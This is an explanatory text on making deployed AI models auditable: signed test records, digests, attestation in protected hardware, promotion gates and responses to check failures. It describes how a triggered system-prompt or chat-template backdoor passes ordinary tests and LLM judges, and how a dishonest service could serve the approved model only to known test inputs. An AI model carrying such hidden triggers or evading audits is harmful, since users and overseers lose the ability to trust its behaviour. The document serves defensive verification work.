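| Tester | The identity behind the signature | Users couldn't decide whether to believe the result |

If a second language model judges the answers, the test-suite digest should cover that model too, because a different judge could give different scores.

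Signed scores can still be false, and a dishonest tester could also enter a false date or choose the thresholds after the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which a timestamp from an outside authority is signed together with digests of the model's input and output. A tester who gets such a timestamp for the thresholds before the test can later prove that the thresholds came first.

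A developer can mislead users with accurate records by choosing which ones to publish. Imamura (2026) warns in *Attestable Audit* that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and its developer tests it on ten different sets of 200. The best of the ten scores will be about 84% on average. Imamura therefore recommends that users specify the audit they require instead of accepting whichever result the developer presents.

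### Names that don't identify a model

Many evaluations of online services identify the tested system only by its public name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define when a claim about such a system is still usable later. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that somebody reaches through the identifier i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, country or account. If C is the set of all circumstances in which people want to rely on the claim, the identifier is stable when

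r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

where s is a single configuration. A claim is bound if its identifier is stable in this sense and actually leads to a configuration. Otherwise the claim is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but later users can't tell whether they have the same system.

In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

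OpenAI's API returned a more detailed identifier called system_fingerprint, which the company described as identifying the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They kept the prompt, settings, account and network address the same.

Each model name returned 37 to 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never made up more than 18.8% of the total. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to indicate a fixed version, but even these returned 37 to 163 fingerprints each. The values weren't random, since the undated gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the version dated August 2024, which fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-4o pointed to that version.

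The study shows that the field can't serve as a stable identifier. A new value doesn't prove that the parameters changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and the difference might only reflect another type of GPU. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

A root value doesn't have this problem, but users of an online service still need evidence that the service runs the files that the root value was computed from. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions, and external behavioural tests when the provider won't cooperate.

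### Running the tests in protected hardware

The developer of a closed model may not want to give an auditor the parameters, and the auditor may not want to show the developer the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by running the tests in a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into.

The environment starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor check this attestation, then use the key to encrypt and upload the model and the tests. The environment decrypts and hashes them, runs the tests, and posts the result to a public log with an attestation that ties it to the digests of the model and the tests. Later, the developer loads the model into another protected environment to serve users. That environment shuts down if the model's digest differs from the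 one in the log. Every answer comes with an attestation covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

The printed algorithm signs the digests of the model and tests but not the result, although according to the text the attestation includes all three. A program that followed the algorithm exactly would let someone attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In their set-up, the model had to run on a CPU.

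| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary server, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, with 16-bit parameters | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected environment therefore took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary CPU and 48 times as long as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the second comparison, but that is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU. At these speeds, 1,600 answers of 50 tokens would take about 12 hours in the protected environment and cost less than $5, so the delay matters more than the money. The researchers expect hardware with protected GPUs to reduce the slowdown to as little as a factor of five, but they haven't measured this.

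The test record should apply only to the root of the model that the auditor tested. The proposal to test a quantized model, prove that it came from the full model, and then deploy the full model goes further than the evidence supports. The proof shows where the quantized model came from, but not that the two models behave alike, and a dishonest publisher can make them behave differently on purpose.

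Imamura describes a similar design and suggests closed language models as one application, but the prototype only runs a security scanner on Python code. The paper also discusses the TEE.fail attack, which extracts signing keys from current protected hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machine. If the manufacturer later revokes the platform version that issued a certificate, the auditor has to rerun the tests to replace the certificate.

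### The promotion gate

Test records only protect users if the operator refuses to release models without them. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic promotion gate, which every model, adapter, dataset or software package must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate receives the files together with claims about how somebody made them and how others can safely use them. These claims can include a summary of test results. The gate rejects unsafe file formats, verifies any signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It then makes one of three decisions, and logs its reasons:

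- Allow means that the evidence satisfies the operator's policy.
- Quarantine means that evidence is missing or inconclusive, so a person has to investigate.
- Block means that the gate has found a serious risk.

In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can then convert it to a safe format or obtain a signature. If the organisation also loads the model in a sandbox and sees unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it.

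*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper with no measured results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delays, false alarms on clean files, and the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. That share would be misleading without a measure of false alarms, because a gate that flagged everything would score 100%.

For a model release, the operator can set the gate to allow the model only if an accepted tester has signed a record with the same root value as the files, and the scores meet the operator's own thresholds. The operator shouldn't rely on the thresholds in the record, because the tester may have set them too low.

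The gate must also stop anyone from reusing an old approval. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), every request to deploy software gets its own identifier, and three separate systems sign statements about the build, the code review and the security scan. The gate rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or contains another request's identifier. Permission to deploy a model should apply only once, even though the model's test record can stay valid for many deployments.

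### When the two checks disagree

After release, each round of checks on a server has four possible outcomes.

| Digest | Tests | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | A sound system, or a fault that the tests can't find, such as a backdoor | Keep serving and continue the scheduled checks |
| Pass | Fail | A wrong setting, a fault in the serving software or hardware, a change to an unlisted file, or a bad test | Repeat the failed tests. If they fail again, remove the server and compare it with a trusted machine |
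| Fail | Pass | An unrecorded update, a harmless bit flip, a wrong reference digest, or tampering that avoids the tests | Remove the server and find out what changed and why |
| Fail | Fail | The wrong version, damaged files or memory, or crude tampering | Remove the server, save the evidence, check the other servers and reload a verified copy |

In the third row's case, it is dangerous to keep the server running even though all the tests passed. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model's system prompt an extra instruction that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on all 120 ordinary tasks, but on 58 requests with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The prompt's digest was wrong, although the tests could not detect the change.

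The signed test record doesn't help either, because it applies to the approved root. The altered copy has passed only the short routine tests, and nobody has run the full set required for a release on it.

Many mismatches will be harmless. Su and colleagues also reworded a system prompt and installed a minor software update. Both changed the digests, but neither changed any of the system's decisions. If an operator wants to keep such a change, the gate can process it like any other release and the tester can sign a record for the new root. This takes longer than making an exception, but an attacker could also use the exception.

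A matching digest can't override failed tests either. Su and colleagues' manifest didn't list the temperature setting. When they raised it from 0 to 0.7, every digest still matched but a third of the outputs changed. An instruction inserted through an unlisted chat template changed 77.5% of the outputs. In both cases at least 90% of the outputs still passed the ordinary scoring rules, so a task test with a 90% threshold would have missed the changes. Comparing the outputs with golden outputs would probably have revealed both changes.

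### A measured comparison

In their main experiment, Su and colleagues compared tests and digests on the same systems. They altered one listed component at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the search documents, and used several methods to score 7,560 outputs from the original and altered systems.

| Check | Original systems accepted | Altered systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
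| Strict scoring rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Digests | 100% | 0% |

The perfect result for digests follows from the design, because every alteration changed a component in the manifest. Some alterations were impossible for the semantic tests to detect. For example, one changed the description of the installed software and had almost no effect on the answers they check.

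Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at noticing tampering, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-5-nano accepted more altered outputs than the ordinary rules did, and the gap between original and altered systems shrank from 9.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But with Qwen3-8B, the gap grew to 10.6 points. Asking GPT-5-nano directly to look for signs of tampering didn't work, since it flagged 54.0% of original outputs and 52.6% of outputs from systems with an altered prompt.

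The digests alone would have rejected all the altered systems in the table, so requiring the tests to pass as well would not have caught any more of them. In this experiment, the tests could add protection only for unlisted components, and they could miss changes even there. When the researchers hid the trigger instruction in the unlisted chat template, the digests matched and the ordinary tests showed no change, yet 86.2% of the triggered outputs were harmful.

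No published study seems to compare structural, semantic and combined checks on a running service with a realistic mix of faults and false alarms. The case for using both kinds of check therefore rests on the different faults each can detect, and nobody knows how much combining them improves detection in practice.

### A release of the example model

Suppose a company wants to run the example model on 20 servers, with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 to save memory.

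The company first approves the 16-bit model. Its engineers compute the root value and check it against the publisher's signature. They set the thresholds, then ask the model 1,600 questions, run a set of safety tests, and sign a record. The model gets 1,290 questions right, or 80.6%, above the 78% threshold.

Next they convert the parameters, which shrink to about 8 billion bytes plus the step sizes used for rounding. They sign a record of the original root, the conversion program, its settings and the digest of the result. In *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracing how a model was made, each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the start. A second engineer repeats the conversion on another machine and gets the same digest. The company then writes a new manifest for the 8-bit model, including the serving software and its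 settings, and computes a new root.

The 8-bit model has to take the tests again. It gets 1,274 of the same 1,600 questions right, a net loss of 16, or one percentage point. Behind that figure are 48 questions that only the 16-bit model answered correctly and 32 that only the 8-bit model did. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is close to

√(48 + 32) ≈ 8.9 questions.

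The company requires 95% confidence that the true loss is below two percentage points, or 32 questions. The upper limit is 16 + 1.645 × 8.9, or about 30.7 questions, so the model narrowly passes. If each model had answered a different set of 1,600 questions, the standard error would have been about 22.6 questions and the upper limit about 53, so the model would have failed with the same scores.

Random token choice can also affect scores. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on three CPU set-ups, using 500 questions from a general-knowledge test. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. A rule that rejected any model whose score dropped by more than two points could therefore have rejected an unchanged model.

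The engineers also have to rerun all the safety tests on the 8-bit model, because quantization could introduce harmful behaviour. Once it passes, they record its answers to 300 golden inputs on a trusted machine. They can't reuse the 16-bit model's answers, since rounding will have changed some of them. They sign a test record for the new root, and the gate allows the release.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it. Software on each of the company's servers reads the files into private memory, checks them against the signed manifest and rejects the model if any are missing, extra or altered. *BadEngram* (2026), which describes a backdoor in a model's built-in memory component, provides a program for this check. The program accepted a signed full-size model and, after the attack, flagged exactly the six altered tensors. After checking the files, each server hashes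 the parameters in GPU memory and runs 20 golden inputs. It receives users' requests only after passing all these checks.

### Scheduled checks and alarms

Once the servers are running, each one hashes its parameters every minute and the other listed files every hour. A single mismatch triggers an alarm, because rounding doesn't affect a digest of stored data. The software removes the server from service and then hashes the data again. If the second digest is correct, the fault may be in the hashing program or the hardware, and it still needs investigation.

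Golden inputs require more tolerance for occasional failures. Suppose a sound server fails each one 0.1% of the time, and the software raises an alarm only if the same input fails twice in a row. Running all 300 inputs on every server every hour would mean 144,000 tests a day and about one false alarm a week. Running 20 inputs an hour on each server, and all 300 once a night, would reduce that to 15,600 tests a day and about one false alarm every two months. Faults that affect many answers should still show up within a few hours, but rarer ones may not show up until the nightly run.

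To catch intermittent faults, the company also counts first failures. The hourly runs include 9,600 tests a day, of which 9.6 should fail by chance. If the failures are independent, an alarm set at 20 failures a day will go off falsely on about 0.2% of days, or once every 15 months. A fault that randomly spoils 1% of the answers would add about 96 failures a day and almost certainly trigger the alarm.

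Some tests need stricter rules. If the model gives a dangerous answer when it should have refused, the software should remove the server without waiting for a second failure.

### Public and private test inputs

A dishonest service that knows the test inputs could send them to the approved model and use a cheaper one for everybody else. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend dividing the inputs into public and private sets. Outsiders can use the public set to repeat the test, and the tester regularly changes the private set. If a service still passes the public tests but starts failing the private ones, it may have adapted to the public set.

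The private questions may be harder, so the tester should compare the service with the approved copy on each set. Suppose the approved copy gets 95% right on both sets, and the service gets 95% of 200 public questions right and 85% of 200 private ones. The service's ten-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about three points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A private input stops being private once the tester sends it to a service that logs requests. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest making the tests look like normal traffic by varying accounts, locations and times, but the provider still receives the text. The tester can replace the oldest quarter of the private set every month, so that no input is used for more than four months and most of the set stays the same from month to month. The tester must keep a verified copy of the approved model in working order to produce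 the answers to new inputs.

The signed test record can include a digest of the private question set without revealing the questions. The tester should add a long random value before hashing, or somebody could guess a short question and check the guess against the digest. After retiring the set, the tester can publish the questions and the random value so that anyone can confirm these questions were used.

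Rotating the test questions makes the tests harder to prepare for, but new ordinary questions are no more likely than the old ones to contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Quarantine and the return to a safe version

When an alarm goes off, the company first stops sending requests to the affected server. Engineers should save its logs, files and, if possible, the contents of its memory before restarting it, because a restart would erase evidence of a change in memory. They then compare the block digests with the stored tree to find the altered data. If only one server has a flipped bit, they can test its memory, reload the model and repeat all the loading checks.

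If several servers show the same mismatch, they probably share a cause, such as a bad update or an intruder with access to all of them. Reloading from the same storage could bring the fault back, so the engineers need a separate verified copy. They should also pause all releases until they know how the change reached the servers.

If every digest matches but the model is faulty, the company has to return to an earlier version. It can do this quickly only if it has kept that version's complete set of files, including the matching template, settings and search index, along with its test record and golden outputs. The publisher or operator then signs the old root under a higher version number, so that the servers' rollback protection accepts it.

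An earlier version's test record may no longer be enough to justify going back to it. If engineers have discovered a new kind of attack since those tests, they should test the version against it before using it again. They should also check why they replaced that version. If it leaked private data, for example, going back to it would remove the current fault but bring back the leak, and the company may have to suspend the service until it has a safe version.
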